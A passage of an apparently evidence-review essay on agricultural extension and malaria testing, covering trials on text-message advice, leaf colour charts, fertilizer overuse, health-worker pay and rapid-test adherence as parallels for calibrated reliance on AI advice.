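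Texting advice to farmers is simpler still. *Digital Information Provision and Behavior Change* (Fabregas, Kremer and colleagues, 2025) pooled six East African text-message programmes covering 128,000 farmers. The messages multiplied the odds of following a recommendation by 1.22 (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 1.29). If 10 percent of farmers would have followed the advice without texts, about 12 percent would with them, and if 30 percent would have, about 34 percent would. Most single trials cannot detect an effect this small, which may be why some earlier studies found no effect.

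Repeating the messages helped, but Fabregas and colleagues found no extra effect from adding detail or phone calls to the texts. They also reported, in a 2024 version of the paper, that the effects diminished over time. More detail may still have improved farmers' choices without changing the adoption rate, if it persuaded some to adopt and about as many not to.

### People and phones together

Most plans for AI in extension combine the two routes by giving an agent a digital tool. The evidence on combinations is thin and mixed. Over two years, the Gujarat farmers who also had a yearly in-person session used the phone service for about an hour longer than those who had only the phone service. This suggests that meeting someone encourages use, but farmers without the session still used the service for more than six hours.

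In Ethiopia, farmers were much more willing to listen to an agent than to an automated call. *Lessons from the Digital Agricultural Advisory Services (DAAS) Project in Ethiopia* (Abate, McNamara and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,599 wheat farmers in 371 groups. Agents showed some groups short videos and led a discussion. Other groups got the videos and discussion plus recorded phone reminders, and a control group got none of these.

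About 85 percent of farmers in the two treatment groups attended a video session. Only 23 percent of those who were supposed to receive phone messages remembered getting one, and a third of them listened to the end. Farmers mistrusted automated calls and worried about being charged. The messages had no measurable effect beyond that of the videos.

The videos did change how people farmed. Farmers in the video groups were 12 percent more likely than the control group to plant in rows and 21 percent more likely to sow less seed per hectare than usual. The true effects may be larger, since 52 percent of the control group had also seen a video. Yields had not risen after 12 months.

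Farmers sowed less, which promotion alone would not produce. But everyone received the same recommendation, so this shows that agents can teach people to use less, not that farmers can work out which of them should.

In *Information delivery in times of crisis*, Goeb, Maredia and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in Myanmar after the military coup, when trust in outside information was low. They sent maize farmers guidance on fall armyworm, a caterpillar that destroys the crop. Some farmers received only text messages, while others also had support from a lead farmer.

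Both groups learned more than a control group. There was also suggestive evidence that farmers with a lead farmer's support used pesticides more effectively to limit damage than those who had only texts. They also spent more on pesticides and hired labour than the control group. Better use of a product is closer to calibrated reliance than more use of it, so this is one of the more encouraging results for human intermediaries, though also one of the least certain.

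### Cost and reach

The phone services had smaller effects per person than rewarded peer farmers, but they cost far less and reached many more people.

| Programme | Change in farming practice | Cost | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded peer farmers, Malawi (BenYishay and Mobarak) | Pit planting up 10 points; composting up 26 | $17 per household | About half of 45 villages |
| Voice service and hotline, Gujarat (Cole and Fernando) | Cotton-input index up 0.13 standard deviations | $7 per farmer for nine months | 800 households |
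| Voice service, Odisha (Cole and colleagues) | Practice indices up 0.05 to 0.11 standard deviations | $0.37 per farmer per year | 2.7 million users in 2022, later 6.9 million |
| Text messages, East Africa (Fabregas and colleagues) | Odds of adoption up 1.22-fold | Low enough to be cost-effective | 128,000 farmers |

The Malawi programme cost $17 per household, or $167 for each household that took up pit planting and $65 for each that took up composting. Ama Krushi cost 37 cents per farmer, so it would match the $167 figure if it persuaded one farmer in 450 to change a practice. It raised the share of farmers using several practices, such as planting fresh seed and applying zinc, by a few percentage points, which is far more than one in 450.

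The comparison is somewhat biased in the phone's favour, because digging pits across a field is a bigger change than adding zinc, and the Malawi figure includes the cost of all the researchers' surveys. Adjustments for these differences would have to be enormous to reverse the ranking. The Malawi programme still looks worthwhile on its own. BenYishay and Mobarak estimate that pit planting returned $4.50 for every dollar spent, using the larger of their two yield figures. The smaller one would give about $2.70.

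Ama Krushi also reaches fewer farmers than it registers. In the first season, farmers in the Odisha trial answered 55 percent of its calls and heard most of the message in only 24 percent. Only 4 percent of farmers submitted a question. But extension agents also reach few farmers. Odisha had roughly 4,900 extension workers for more than eight million farmers, and only a quarter of the farmers in the trial had sought advice from a government agent.

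For a simple recommendation that suits nearly everyone in an area, then, a phone message is usually more cost-effective than an agent. The case for agents is stronger where people distrust advice given by phone, as in Ethiopia, or where the advice takes skill to apply, as it may have in Myanmar. Advice on judging a chatbot's answers probably takes skill to apply too, although none of these trials taught anything like it.

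### Who decided where the technology was suitable

Kondylis et al. and Fabregas et al. report only adoption, and Ragasa reports only adoption and awareness. The trials in Malawi, Gujarat, Odisha and Ethiopia also measured yields, the Myanmar trial looked at damage control, and the Ugandan trial counted deaths.

Even the trials with better outcomes did not test whether farmers could tell suitable from unsuitable advice, because the organisers had usually made that judgement for them. BenYishay and Mobarak promoted pit planting in four dry districts and composting in four wetter ones, so no village had to work out which method suited its climate. Ama Krushi did not recommend flood-tolerant seed to farmers on high ground or drought-tolerant seed to farmers on low ground, and it timed its sowing advice to come after enough rain had fallen. A farmer who followed every recommendation would have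 done well without knowing why the advice varied from place to place.

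## Using a recommended technology too much or in the wrong place

Without organisers to decide where a technology belongs, some farmers will use it where it doesn't help them, or use too much of it. This over-adoption takes three forms, all of which look like success in an adoption count. A farmer can get the dose wrong, by spreading more fertilizer than the crop can absorb or spreading it at the wrong time. A farmer can use a method on land where it doesn't work. Or a farmer can expect too much, and spend money or labour for a gain that turns out to be small.

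Researchers know far more about wrong doses than about the other two, mainly because fertilizer is easy to measure.

### Matching rice leaves to a colour chart in Bangladesh

Nearly every rice farmer in Bangladesh uses urea, a nitrogen fertilizer. Soil doesn't hold urea for long, so whatever the plants don't absorb soon escapes into the air or water. The government was paying about half the price in 2012–13, so farmers could cheaply buy an extra bag in case the crop needed it.

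Islam and Beg (2021), in *Rule-of-Thumb Instructions to Improve Fertilizer Management*, tested a way of letting the plant settle the question. Rice that lacks nitrogen has pale leaves, and a leaf colour chart is a plastic strip with four shades of green to hold against them. The trial covered about 2,000 farmers in 105 villages, and a lottery gave half of them a chart and training. A government extension worker or agriculture officer led a session in each village at the start of the 2013 dry season. Staff from a local non-profit visited farmers who had missed it and later gave a refresher. The rule was short:

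1. Wait until 21 days after planting, then compare a leaf with the chart.
2. If the leaf is pale, spread 9 kilograms of urea on each third of an acre and check again in ten days.
3. If the leaf is dark, spread nothing and check again in five days.
4. Stop when the rice flowers.

Fewer than one in five farmers had been waiting 21 days, and the average dose was nearly twice the one in the rule.

Farmers in the chart group used 8 percent less urea over the season than the control group. Their yields were 3 to 7 percent higher, depending on the estimation method, but some of those estimates could easily be due to chance, so Islam and Beg claim only that yields did not fall. In the chart group, 56 percent of farmers said they had used the chart, compared with 5.5 percent of the control group. If the training affected urea use only through the chart, the farmers who used the chart because of the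 trial cut their urea by about 16 percent.

Farmers also cut urea at the right times. They reduced doses by 6 percent in the weeks when rice gains little from urea, with no measurable change in the weeks when it gains most. The trial is therefore good evidence that farmers became choosier about when to fertilize. The evidence that the right farmers cut back is weaker, because urea use fell among light users as well as heavy ones.

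Most of the saving may not come from the chart itself. Islam and Beg attribute it mainly to a later start, and "wait 21 days" is the same instruction for every field. Even with that instruction, the share of farmers who waited rose only from about 12 to 16 percent.

The whole package cost $2.60 per farmer and saved urea worth $2.39 in its first season, so it would pay for itself by the second. But because of the subsidy, the farmer's share of the saving was little more than a dollar. That gave farmers little reason to change a habit, which may partly explain why they had not corrected the mistake despite decades of experience with urea.

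### Training against excess fertilizer in China

*Three Essays on Development in China* (Lin, 2022) reports that China has less than a tenth of the world's arable land but uses about 28 percent of its fertilizer. One of the essays, written with Binkai Chen and Ao Wang, describes a trial with 1,200 rice farmers in 200 villages in Hunan province. The provincial government had already tested soil across the area, but fewer than 5 percent of the farmers had access to the results.

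The researchers randomly assigned the villages to four groups. Farmers in the first group received the soil results for their plots. The second group also got a phone app that turned the results into instructions on how much of each fertilizer to apply and when. The third got both, plus a one-to-one session with an extension specialist, and the fourth got nothing.

Soil results alone had no significant effect, probably because farmers could not work out a dose from the laboratory figures. With the app, farmers used 13 to 15 percent less nitrogen, whether or not they had met a specialist, and their yields rose by 5 to 7 percent. They spent the same amount on fertilizer because they bought more phosphorus and potassium, which they had been neglecting.

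The app alone would have been enough for nitrogen. But farmers who also met a specialist increased their potassium use about twice as much as those with only the app, and their understanding of what each nutrient does improved almost twice as much.

Lin attributes the original mistake to the fact that nitrogen visibly turns leaves greener, while the effects of phosphorus and potassium are not visible. Farmers took greener leaves as a sign of a better harvest. In a second phase, the researchers gave out leaf colour charts. Nitrogen use fell by 12 percent, and the change in fertilizer raised yields by an estimated 3.4 percent. Although the chart covers neither phosphorus nor potassium, the shares of farmers using them also rose by nearly 7 percentage points each. In the control group, 4 percent used phosphorus and 9 percent used potassium. According to the trial's registry entry, *Causal Misperception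 and Persistent Fertilizer Overuse in China* (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2020), the main comparison was between villages that had earlier received only soil results and the original control villages. Since the soil results had no effect by themselves, this is a fairly clean test of the chart.

Studies in Shandong province relied more on agents. In *Farmer's Adoption of Improved Nitrogen Management Strategies in Maize Production in Shandong*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2012) describe how soil scientists trained one agent from each of six townships, and the agents then taught villagers. The agents recommended 150 to 180 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, with about a third applied before the maize had ten leaves and the rest afterwards. Farmers cut the total amount they used but did not split it correctly between early and late doses.

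In *Impacts of training on farmers' nitrogen use in maize production in Shandong*, Huang, Xiang and colleagues (2012) reported a 22 percent reduction in nitrogen use among trained farmers, who still used more than the recommended amount. Their abstract gives no yield figure. They identified trained farmers by asking who had taken part, so some of the difference may reflect who chose to attend. In a later paper on 813 maize farmers, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2013) concluded that farmers had only partly adopted the advice.

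Jia, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Excessive Nitrogen Use in Chinese Wheat Production Through Knowledge Training*, found that training cut nitrogen use on wheat by 7 percent with no effect on yields. The agents in that study had cash rewards and political encouragement. In counties where township governments kept agents busy with other work, money alone did not produce results.

| Study | Crop and place | What farmers received | Fertilizer | Yield |
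|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Beg | Rice, Bangladesh | Leaf colour chart and training | Urea down 8% | Up 3–7%, uncertain |
| Lin | Rice, Hunan | App, with or without a specialist | Nitrogen down 13–15% | Up 5–7% |
| Lin | Rice, Hunan | Leaf colour chart | Nitrogen down 12% | Up 3.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | Wheat, Shandong | Training by rewarded agents | Nitrogen down 7% | No effect |

A much larger campaign had similar results. The World Economic Forum's *China cut fertilizer use and still increased crop yields* (2018) describes how 21 million farmers received specific advice on varieties, planting dates, seed and fertilizer over a decade. Fertilizer use fell an average of 15 percent and yields rose 11 percent. The farmers changed so many things at once that nobody can say how much of the yield gain came from better fertilizer use.

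Ordinary classes have a poorer record. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Long-term reduction of nitrogen fertilizer use through knowledge training in rice production*, followed households for seven years and found that traditional training had not reduced nitrogen use. They argue that lasting cuts need intensive guidance in the field. *The Role of Agricultural Training on Fertilizer Use Knowledge* (Pan and Zhang, 2018) reports a randomized trial with 687 rice farmers, in which guidance in the field improved farmers' knowledge by almost 40 percent, while classroom teaching did not improve it.

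### When the average hides the improvement

A farmer field school is a course in which a group of farmers learns through observation and experiment. China's agriculture ministry set up such schools to reduce fertilizer use. *Assessing the impact of farmer field schools on fertiliser use in China* (Burger, Fu and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomized trial of these schools with rice farmers in Anhui and tomato growers in Hebei.

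On average, the rice schools seemed to have no effect. Farmers who attended cut their nitrogen use by 32 kilograms per hectare, but farmers in control villages cut theirs by 37, perhaps because heavy rain had damaged the previous crop and excess nitrogen makes rice more likely to fall over.

But agronomists recommended 165 to 180 kilograms, and before the trial many farmers used far more or far less. Among those who later attended the schools, the fifth who used the most averaged 320 kilograms, and the fifth who used the least averaged 69. Burger and colleagues therefore measured how far each farmer was above or below the recommended range. The schools reduced this distance by 14 to 16 kilograms relative to the control villages.

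Most of the clear improvement was among the light users. The lowest fifth raised their nitrogen use by 45 kilograms, compared with 20 in the control group. The highest fifth cut theirs by 114 kilograms, compared with 97 in the control group, but that difference could be due to chance. So a programme meant to curb excess may have done more for farmers who were using too little. The result is still among the best evidence of calibrated reliance in this literature, because after the same course some farmers used more nitrogen and others used less.

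The tomato schools didn't bring growers closer to the recommended amount. Burger and colleagues point out that tomato growers are relatively prosperous and attract fertilizer dealers, who hold their own training sessions. Some of that training may have contradicted what the schools taught.

### Row planting in Ethiopia

Teff is a grain with tiny seeds that Ethiopian farmers traditionally scatter by hand. After promising results on experimental plots, the government campaigned for widespread planting in rows, with less seed. Researchers then ran a randomized trial in villages the campaign had reached.

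The yield gains from row planting shrank as conditions came closer to ordinary farming. Vandercasteelen, Dereje and colleagues (2020) found a significant gain on village demonstration plots that extension agents managed, though smaller than at experiment stations, and no significant effect on farmers' own land. An earlier research note, *The Impact of the Promotion of Row Planting on Farmers' Teff Yields* (2013), had reported a positive but moderate gain, well short of what farmers expected. It attributed the shortfall to poor implementation and methodological problems, and probably to over-optimism about how row planting would perform on real farms.

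The two accounts are closer than they look, since a trial can easily fail to distinguish a modest gain from zero. The evidence on labour is clearer. *Labour, profitability and gender impacts of adopting row planting in Ethiopia* (Vandercasteelen, Dereje and colleagues, 2018) reports that row planting took significantly more labour, so output per hour of work fell substantially, and profits did not rise significantly. The paper suggests that this is why the campaign had limited success. Farmers who went back to scattering seed may have judged row planting more accurately than its promoters did, and may have trusted the next recommendation less.

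The teff case mainly illustrates wrong expectations, but it also shows how a method can end up being used in the wrong place. The demonstration plots were in the farmers' own villages, yet they were a poor guide to the results farmers would get. An agent could have reported the plots' results honestly and still misled the people who came to see them.

There is less evidence on methods that agents promote on physically unsuitable land. Trials seldom test this, because researchers usually choose sites where they expect the technology to work, as they did with pit planting in Malawi. To illustrate the potential loss, suppose a method raises yields by 20 percent on well-drained fields and lowers them by 10 percent on wet ones, and a district has equal areas of each. If every farmer adopts it, the district gains 5 percent. If only those with well-drained fields do, it gains 10 percent. The agent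 would report twice as much adoption in the first case, even though the district would gain only half as much.

### Targets, commissions and reports

An agent with an adoption target has a reason to recruit even the farmer with the wet field. There is little direct evidence that targets cause over-adoption, but agents clearly respond to them. The ministry required the Chinese field schools to enrol a certain number of farmers, and extension staff filled places with farmers the researchers had not invited, including some tomato growers who had never been part of the study. The extra enrolment did farmers no obvious harm, but it made the trial harder to interpret. A quota for fields planted in rows could do more harm, because fields where the extra work earned nothing would count towards it.

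Reports that count only adoption have a similar effect, even without a quota. An agent who talks a farmer out of a bad purchase has nothing to report. Rewards for adoption have the same weakness. Malawi's second-year prize was worth as much for composting as for pit planting, although composting's benefit was less certain.

Commissions give fertilizer dealers an obvious reason to encourage overuse. *Analysis of the Reasons for Overuse of Chemical Fertilizer* (2018), based on field research among Chinese distributors, attributes the problem to product promotion and sales on credit. But Lin doubts that sellers explain the excess in Hunan, where farmers used about the right amount of nitrogen at planting and too much later, when they could see the leaves. A dealer's sales talk would not obviously produce that pattern, whereas a belief that greener leaves are better would. Farmers also overuse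 nitrogen out of fear. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A steady-state N balance approach for sustainable smallholder farming*, describe the excess as "insurance" against a poor harvest. Honest agents on fixed salaries would therefore still meet many farmers who use too much.

### What experiments with health workers' pay can show

Health programmes have tested pay more carefully than agricultural ones. In Uganda, the non-profit BRAC recruits village women to give health advice and sell health products. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied what happened when BRAC advertised this new job with different levels of expected pay. According to a summary of the paper, higher pay attracted 36 percent more applicants but put off the women who cared most about helping others. People took high pay as a sign that the job did less good for the community. The more socially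 motivated recruits performed better and were 13 percentage points more likely to stay.

Pay can therefore affect who becomes an adviser, even before any selling begins. A programme that advertises large commissions might recruit people who are more willing to push unnecessary products. Deserranno's result makes that plausible but does not establish it, because an adviser can stay in the job and perform well while still selling families things they do not need.

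In *When Financial Incentives Backfire*, Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine (2020) came closer to testing a commission. They randomly assigned Ugandan community health workers either to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers had more to gain from each visit, yet they visited substantially fewer households. Interviews and similar evidence suggested that neighbours disapproved of selling and appreciated free delivery.

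So commissions don't always make advisers pushy. In a village where the adviser lives among the customers, embarrassment may discourage selling more than profit encourages it. But the two groups differed in the price families paid as well as in the worker's reward. The number of visits also doesn't measure how many treatments went to children who didn't need them, since a worker could make fewer visits and oversell on every one. The result may also apply poorly to a dealer in a market town, whose customers already expect a sales pitch.

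Other pay experiments also don't test for over-selling. In Sierra Leone, Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, found that bonuses produced the most health visits when frontline workers and their supervisors shared them equally. A newer Ugandan study, *Effects of financial compensation structures on community health worker performance*, favours a fixed stipend with moderate performance pay, which it links to better service delivery. Living Goods, which publishes the study, runs health worker programmes itself. Both studies help managers who want more work done. To detect over-selling, researchers would have to vary the commission and record whether each customer needed the product, which a test result can show for malaria drugs.

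### Where people use too little

In many poor regions, under-use is the bigger problem, and a campaign that focuses too much on preventing over-use could do harm. Lin cites research by Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, who found that Kenyan farmers used too little fertilizer because they put off buying it. The evidence on health is stronger. The Ugandan programme in *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile* used sales margins and small payments for timely services to increase demand, and the fall in child deaths would outweigh the harm from a good deal of unnecessary selling.

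This is a strong argument against applying Chinese policy in Kenya. The fertilizer trials took place in countries where farmers already use a lot of fertilizer, often subsidized, so the trials cannot show how many African farmers use too much. Where almost everyone uses too little, "use more" is a good message, and agents may do best just to spread it.

A regional shortage is a poor guide to what any one field needs, however. Farmers in Hunan used too much nitrogen and too little phosphorus and potassium on the same rice. In Anhui, about two-fifths of the farmers who attended the schools had started well below the recommended range for nitrogen, and another two-fifths well above it. Telling the whole group to use more nitrogen, or to use less, would have been wrong for many of them.

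### A rule that depends on the case

The most useful finding here is that agents can reduce overuse when they teach a rule whose answer depends on the case. Simply telling farmers to use less can work where nearly everyone uses too much, as the 22 percent cut in Shandong suggests, but it would mislead the light users in Anhui. Giving farmers information about their own fields is not enough either. The Hunan farmers did nothing with their soil results until an app converted them into doses.

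A leaf colour chart gives farmers something to check in the field just before they act, and an instruction for either result. The 12 percent cut in Hunan is the best evidence for the chart itself, while the Bangladesh trial shows that government agents can teach its use as part of a short course. It is less certain that the habit lasts. Chen and colleagues began revisiting the Hunan farmers in August 2026 to test whether a reminder of how to use the chart improves their decisions nearly six years after they received the chart.

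## When health workers and patients disregard a test result

Like the leaf colour chart, a malaria rapid test lets someone with little training check a single case before acting. But a mistake about malaria can kill a child, while a farmer who misreads the chart wastes some urea or loses some rice, so health workers and patients have stronger reasons to hesitate. The test is the closest older parallel to AI advice because researchers know roughly how accurate it is, community health workers use it after as little as a day's training, and its result often contradicts what the worker and the patient expect.

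### How the test works

The worker pricks the patient's finger and applies a drop of blood to the test, which reacts to proteins from the malaria parasite. Apart from the finger prick, the procedure is much like a COVID-19 home test.

Cohen, Dupas and Schaner (2015), in *Price Subsidies, Diagnostic Tests, and Targeting of Malaria Treatment*, cite estimates that the test misses about 8 percent of infections in the field and gives a false positive for 3 percent of uninfected people. Its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, is therefore about 92 percent, and its specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, is 97 percent. According to *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities associated with inaccurate recording* (2025), the test cannot detect very light infections, or parasites that lack the genes for the proteins it reacts to.

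Health workers in malarial regions used to treat most fevers as malaria. In 2010 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended testing every suspected case before treatment. A patient who tests negative probably has another illness, and taking malaria drugs may delay the right treatment. Unnecessary treatment also uses up scarce drugs and helps parasites become resistant to them.

### What workers did after a negative result

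The ACT Consortium, named after the recommended malaria drugs (artemisinin-based combination therapies), studied what happened when workers received the tests. Bruxvoort, Leurent and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Introducing Malaria Rapid Diagnostic Tests on Fever Case Management*, compared ten of the consortium's studies, covering 562,368 outpatient visits in Afghanistan and five African countries. In nearly all settings, workers with tests prescribed the recommended drugs less often, mostly because they withheld them from patients who tested negative.

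Health workers sometimes gave the drugs to patients who had tested negative. In most settings, fewer than 30 percent of these patients got them, but in clinics in Cameroon and Ghana, 39 to 49 percent did. Where community health workers did the testing, in Uganda and Afghanistan, the figure never exceeded 30 percent. The workers with the least training therefore followed negative results at least as well as many clinic staff, although differences between the countries could explain this. In other African studies, workers disregarded between 0.1 and 81 percent of negative results.

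Workers also failed to act on positive results. In five of the eight African studies, more than 20 percent of patients who tested positive did not get the recommended drugs. Some of these failures were due to shortages rather than judgement. In one part of Tanzania, clinics kept running out of the drugs, so only 18 percent of patients who tested positive got them.

Many patients who no longer got a malaria drug got an antibiotic instead. *Impact of introduction of rapid diagnostic tests for malaria on antibiotic prescribing* (Hopkins, Bruxvoort and colleagues, 2017) examined nine of the ten studies and pooled those that had randomized patients or workers at the same time. In the pooled studies, patients were 21 percent more likely to get an antibiotic where workers had the tests (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 36 percent). Across all nine studies, workers prescribed antibiotics to 69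 percent of patients who tested negative and 40 percent of those who tested positive. Among community health workers in eastern Afghanistan, the share of patients who got an antibiotic rose from 18 to 54 percent.

Hopkins and colleagues could not check whether each patient needed the antibiotic, but it is very unlikely that 69 percent did. In a study of young children with uncomplicated fever in Zanzibar, only 22 percent had an infection that seemed in retrospect to require an antibiotic. Many workers apparently accepted that the patient did not have malaria but still thought the patient should not go home without a strong drug. Similarly, if an AI tool discourages one pesticide, farmers could buy another that the tool does not cover.

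### What customers did in Kenya

Many people with a fever buy medicine from a shop without seeing a health worker. Cohen and colleagues gave more than 2,700 households in western Kenya the chance to buy malaria drugs at a local drug shop, and most of the households were offered a discount of 80 to 92 percent. Some households could also buy a heavily discounted rapid test there.

The discount on tests doubled the share of illnesses tested for malaria, from about 21 to 42 percent, but did not measurably change how many people took the drugs. More than half of those who tested negative still took them. The researchers had advised families to treat children of five and under whatever the result, as official guidelines then recommended, but 49 percent of older patients also took the drugs after a negative result.

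Some families might have been stocking up for the next illness. Cohen and colleagues think this was uncommon, partly because only 16 percent of households used both of their drug vouchers. They suggest people were cautious because the test was new to them and the older method, examining blood under a microscope, was unreliable. One Kenyan study found that microscopy missed 31 percent of infections. Customers who distrusted the new test because of their experience with the old one were making an understandable mistake, which they might correct with time. The trial was too short to show whether they did, and it recorded only 175 negative results.

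Price had a larger effect than the test on who got the drugs. When the discount fell from 92 to 80 percent, the share of discounted drugs that went to people with malaria rose from 56 to 75 percent. Families bought as many doses for children as before but fewer for adults, whose fevers were much less likely to be malaria. Offering the test raised the share by about 8 percentage points on average, which Cohen and colleagues consider a likely upper limit.

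### When overriding a negative result is reasonable

Some people who ignored a negative result may have been right to do so. The chance that a patient has malaria despite testing negative depends on how common malaria is among similar patients:

P(malaria | negative) = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of such patients who have malaria. In the Kenyan study area, malaria caused 38.6 percent of illnesses, so 386 of every 1,000 sick people have malaria. A test with 92 percent sensitivity misses 31 of them. Of the 614 without malaria, 596 correctly test negative. In total, 627 people test negative, and 31 of those results, or about 5 percent, are wrong.

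The answer changes a great deal with age, because people who survive repeated infections develop some immunity. Among people who took the discounted drugs in Kenya, 79 percent of children had malaria, compared with 21 percent of those aged 14 and over. If those figures also hold for the people who take a test, the results are:

| Patient | Chance of malaria before the test | Chance after a negative result |
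|---|---|---|
| Aged 14 or over | 21% | 2% |
| Average sick person | 38.6% | 5% |
| Child | 79% | 24% |

Whether a 5 or 24 percent chance of malaria justifies treatment depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose leaving malaria untreated is ten times as harmful as giving the drug to someone who does not need it. Treating 11 people, one of whom has malaria, then does as much good as harm, so treatment is worthwhile when the chance of malaria is above one in 11, or about 9 percent. Under that assumption, the worker should treat the child despite the negative result and withhold the drug from the other two.

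If untreated malaria is 30 times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 3 percent, and treating the average patient becomes reasonable too. If the family can easily return for another test the next day, waiting is less dangerous and the threshold rises. It also rises if the child might have pneumonia, which can look like malaria and needs a different drug. Two workers can therefore agree on the test's accuracy and still reasonably disagree about what to do.

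Other common reasons for overriding the test are weaker. In *Investigating barriers to adherence to antimalarial prescribing guidelines in public healthcare facilities* (2025), health workers in southern Ethiopia described patients who repeatedly tested negative but still had symptoms of malaria. A nurse said that colleagues then became confident the illness was malaria. If each test's errors were independent, three negative results would leave the average Kenyan patient with about a one in 2,800 chance of having malaria. The errors are not fully independent, since the same kind of test will always miss a parasite that lacks the relevant genes, but further negative results should still make malaria less likely.

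The Ethiopian workers also said that patients who tested negative often recovered after being treated for malaria. That is poor evidence that the test was wrong, because most non-malarial fevers are viral and get better without treatment. A worker who always overrides the test will see many recoveries and may conclude that it misses a lot of malaria. Users of an AI tool could make the same mistake if they override its advice in situations that usually turn out well anyway.

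### How much patients contribute

Health workers often blame patients for unnecessary prescriptions. Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner (2022) tested this explanation in *Does Patient Demand Contribute to the Overuse of Prescription Drugs?*, an experiment at public clinics in and around Bamako, Mali, where national policy allows malaria drugs only after a positive test. The 2019 working paper on the experiment, which involved 2,055 patients at 60 clinics, reports that 58 percent of patients without malaria still got a prescription for malaria drugs on ordinary days.

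On some days, the researchers gave every patient a voucher for free malaria tablets. On other days, they gave the same vouchers to the doctors, who could decide whether to mention them. Either way, a patient needed the doctor's signature to use a voucher. The price of the tablets and the clinic's income from them were also the same under both arrangements, so if doctors prescribed what they thought best, it would make no difference who held the voucher.

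Patients who knew about the voucher from the start were 9 percentage points more likely to use it, and their doctors were 4 points more likely to prescribe a malaria drug. The additional purchases came entirely from the patients with the fewest symptoms of malaria. Lopez and colleagues found no sign that doctors were hiding the vouchers to sell more expensive injections.

The experiment shows that patients can push doctors into prescribing drugs the doctors would rather withhold, but not how much of the 58 percent is due to such pressure. Four points is small next to 58 percent, and in many cases the doctor and the patient may both have wanted the drug.

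Pressure also works better for some drugs than for others. Kwan, Boone and colleagues (2022), in *Do private providers give patients what they demand*, sent actors to 200 private clinics in Kenya to play the mother of a child with watery diarrhoea. Half asked for albendazole, a deworming drug, and half for amoxicillin, an antibiotic, neither of which the child needed. Asking for albendazole raised the share of clinics that provided it from 3 to 34 percent, but asking for amoxicillin made no detectable difference. Kwan and colleagues suggest that providers weigh their business interests against the harm a drug might do, although they did not measure what providers believed about either drug.

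### Training workers to trust the test

In *Do Patients Value High-Quality Medical Care?* (Lopez, Sautmann and Schaner, 2024), the same researchers also found that health workers at 58 of the Malian clinics thought the test detected only 56 percent of uncomplicated malaria cases. In WHO evaluations, the brand these workers used detected more than 90 percent of infections even when there were few parasites in the blood. Workers also believed that 44 percent of their patients had malaria, but tests at patients' homes found it in only 22 percent.

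These two mistakes could explain much of the overprescribing. With the workers' own figures and a specificity of 97 percent, the formula gives a 26 percent chance of malaria after a negative result. With the measured 22 percent and the sensitivity from the Kenyan example, the chance is about 2 percent. A worker who considers untreated malaria ten times as harmful as unnecessary treatment would treat every patient who tests negative if the chance were 26 percent, and none if it were 2 percent. Such a worker may be reasoning well from false information, and that is easier to correct than bad reasoning.

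The researchers tried to correct this by teaching workers at a random half of the clinics how accurate the test was in laboratory and field studies and why unnecessary treatment is dangerous. All the clinics received basic training in the official rules. Workers who had the extra training estimated the test's sensitivity at 80 percent, compared with 60 percent among the others. They also relied on the rapid test alone more often and used the microscope less.

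Their decisions improved too. At clinics with only basic training, workers made the right decision for 41 to 44 percent of patients, prescribing malaria drugs to those who had malaria and not to those who didn't. The extra training raised this by 7 to 13 percentage points, though close to half of patients still got the wrong decision. This is direct evidence that teaching workers how accurate a tool is can improve how they use it, at least for the two months the study lasted.

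Despite the improvement, patients' satisfaction fell by 0.09 standard deviations at the clinics with extra training, mainly among patients who had been wrong about whether they had malaria. Patients at these clinics were better at predicting the result of a later test at home, so they had apparently learned what the test would show without accepting that it was right.

Lopez and colleagues also tried teaching patients directly. On randomly chosen days, patients in the waiting room saw a seven-minute video about why testing matters, how to read a result, and why only people who test positive should take malaria drugs. The video reduced testing by 6 percentage points and did not improve treatment. The researchers suspect that patients who were already sure what they wanted avoided the test. The video is about the closest thing in this research to a short public lesson in AI literacy, and its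 failure is a reason to try such lessons on a small scale first.

### Better care with as many unnecessary drugs

Training can also improve the care health workers give without reducing unnecessary treatment. In rural India, many people rely on informal providers, who practise medicine without formal qualifications. *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial with 304 of them in West Bengal. A lottery gave half of them a place on a nine-month, 72-session course covering basic medicine, when to refer patients, and how to avoid harmful practices.

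Several months after the course, actors visited the providers without warning and described symptoms of angina, asthma or a child's dysentery. Neither the teachers nor the providers knew which illnesses the actors would present. Treatment counted as correct if it included the essential steps, such as giving aspirin or a referral for angina, even if the provider also gave drugs the patient did not need.

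| Share of visits | Untrained providers | Trained providers | Doctors in public clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| Any unnecessary or harmful medicine | 71% | 70% | 88% |

The course raised the rate of correct treatment by 7.9 percentage points, even though the average provider attended only 56 percent of the sessions. It had no effect on unnecessary medicines or on antibiotics. Only 12 percent of visits to trained providers ended with the correct treatment and nothing unnecessary, compared with 11 percent for the untrained group.

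One of the researchers, Abhijit Banerjee, offers two explanations in Asian Scientist's *Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India*. Patients expect drugs and feel cheated without them, and providers earn money by selling them. The trial did not test either. A lack of medical knowledge cannot be the main cause, however, because fully trained doctors in public clinics gave unnecessary medicines even more often. (The figures for doctors come from only 33 visits, but the difference is too large to put down to chance.)

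Unlike patients in Mali, patients in West Bengal rewarded better care. Trained providers saw about one or two more patients a day than untrained ones. They had learned to do more for their patients without withholding anything patients wanted, which may be why they attracted more of them.

### What helps workers follow a negative result

Health workers need more than access to a test. In *Low practical knowledge but high willingness to use malaria rapid diagnostic tests* (2026), 96 percent of the health workers surveyed in the Republic of Congo used rapid tests, but only 36 percent had received training in them and under 8 percent reported following the national guidelines. *Medication safety in older adults in India* (2026) includes a review of 38 studies of efforts to improve the work of informal providers, and concludes that training probably needs supervision alongside it, though the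 evidence is of very low certainty.

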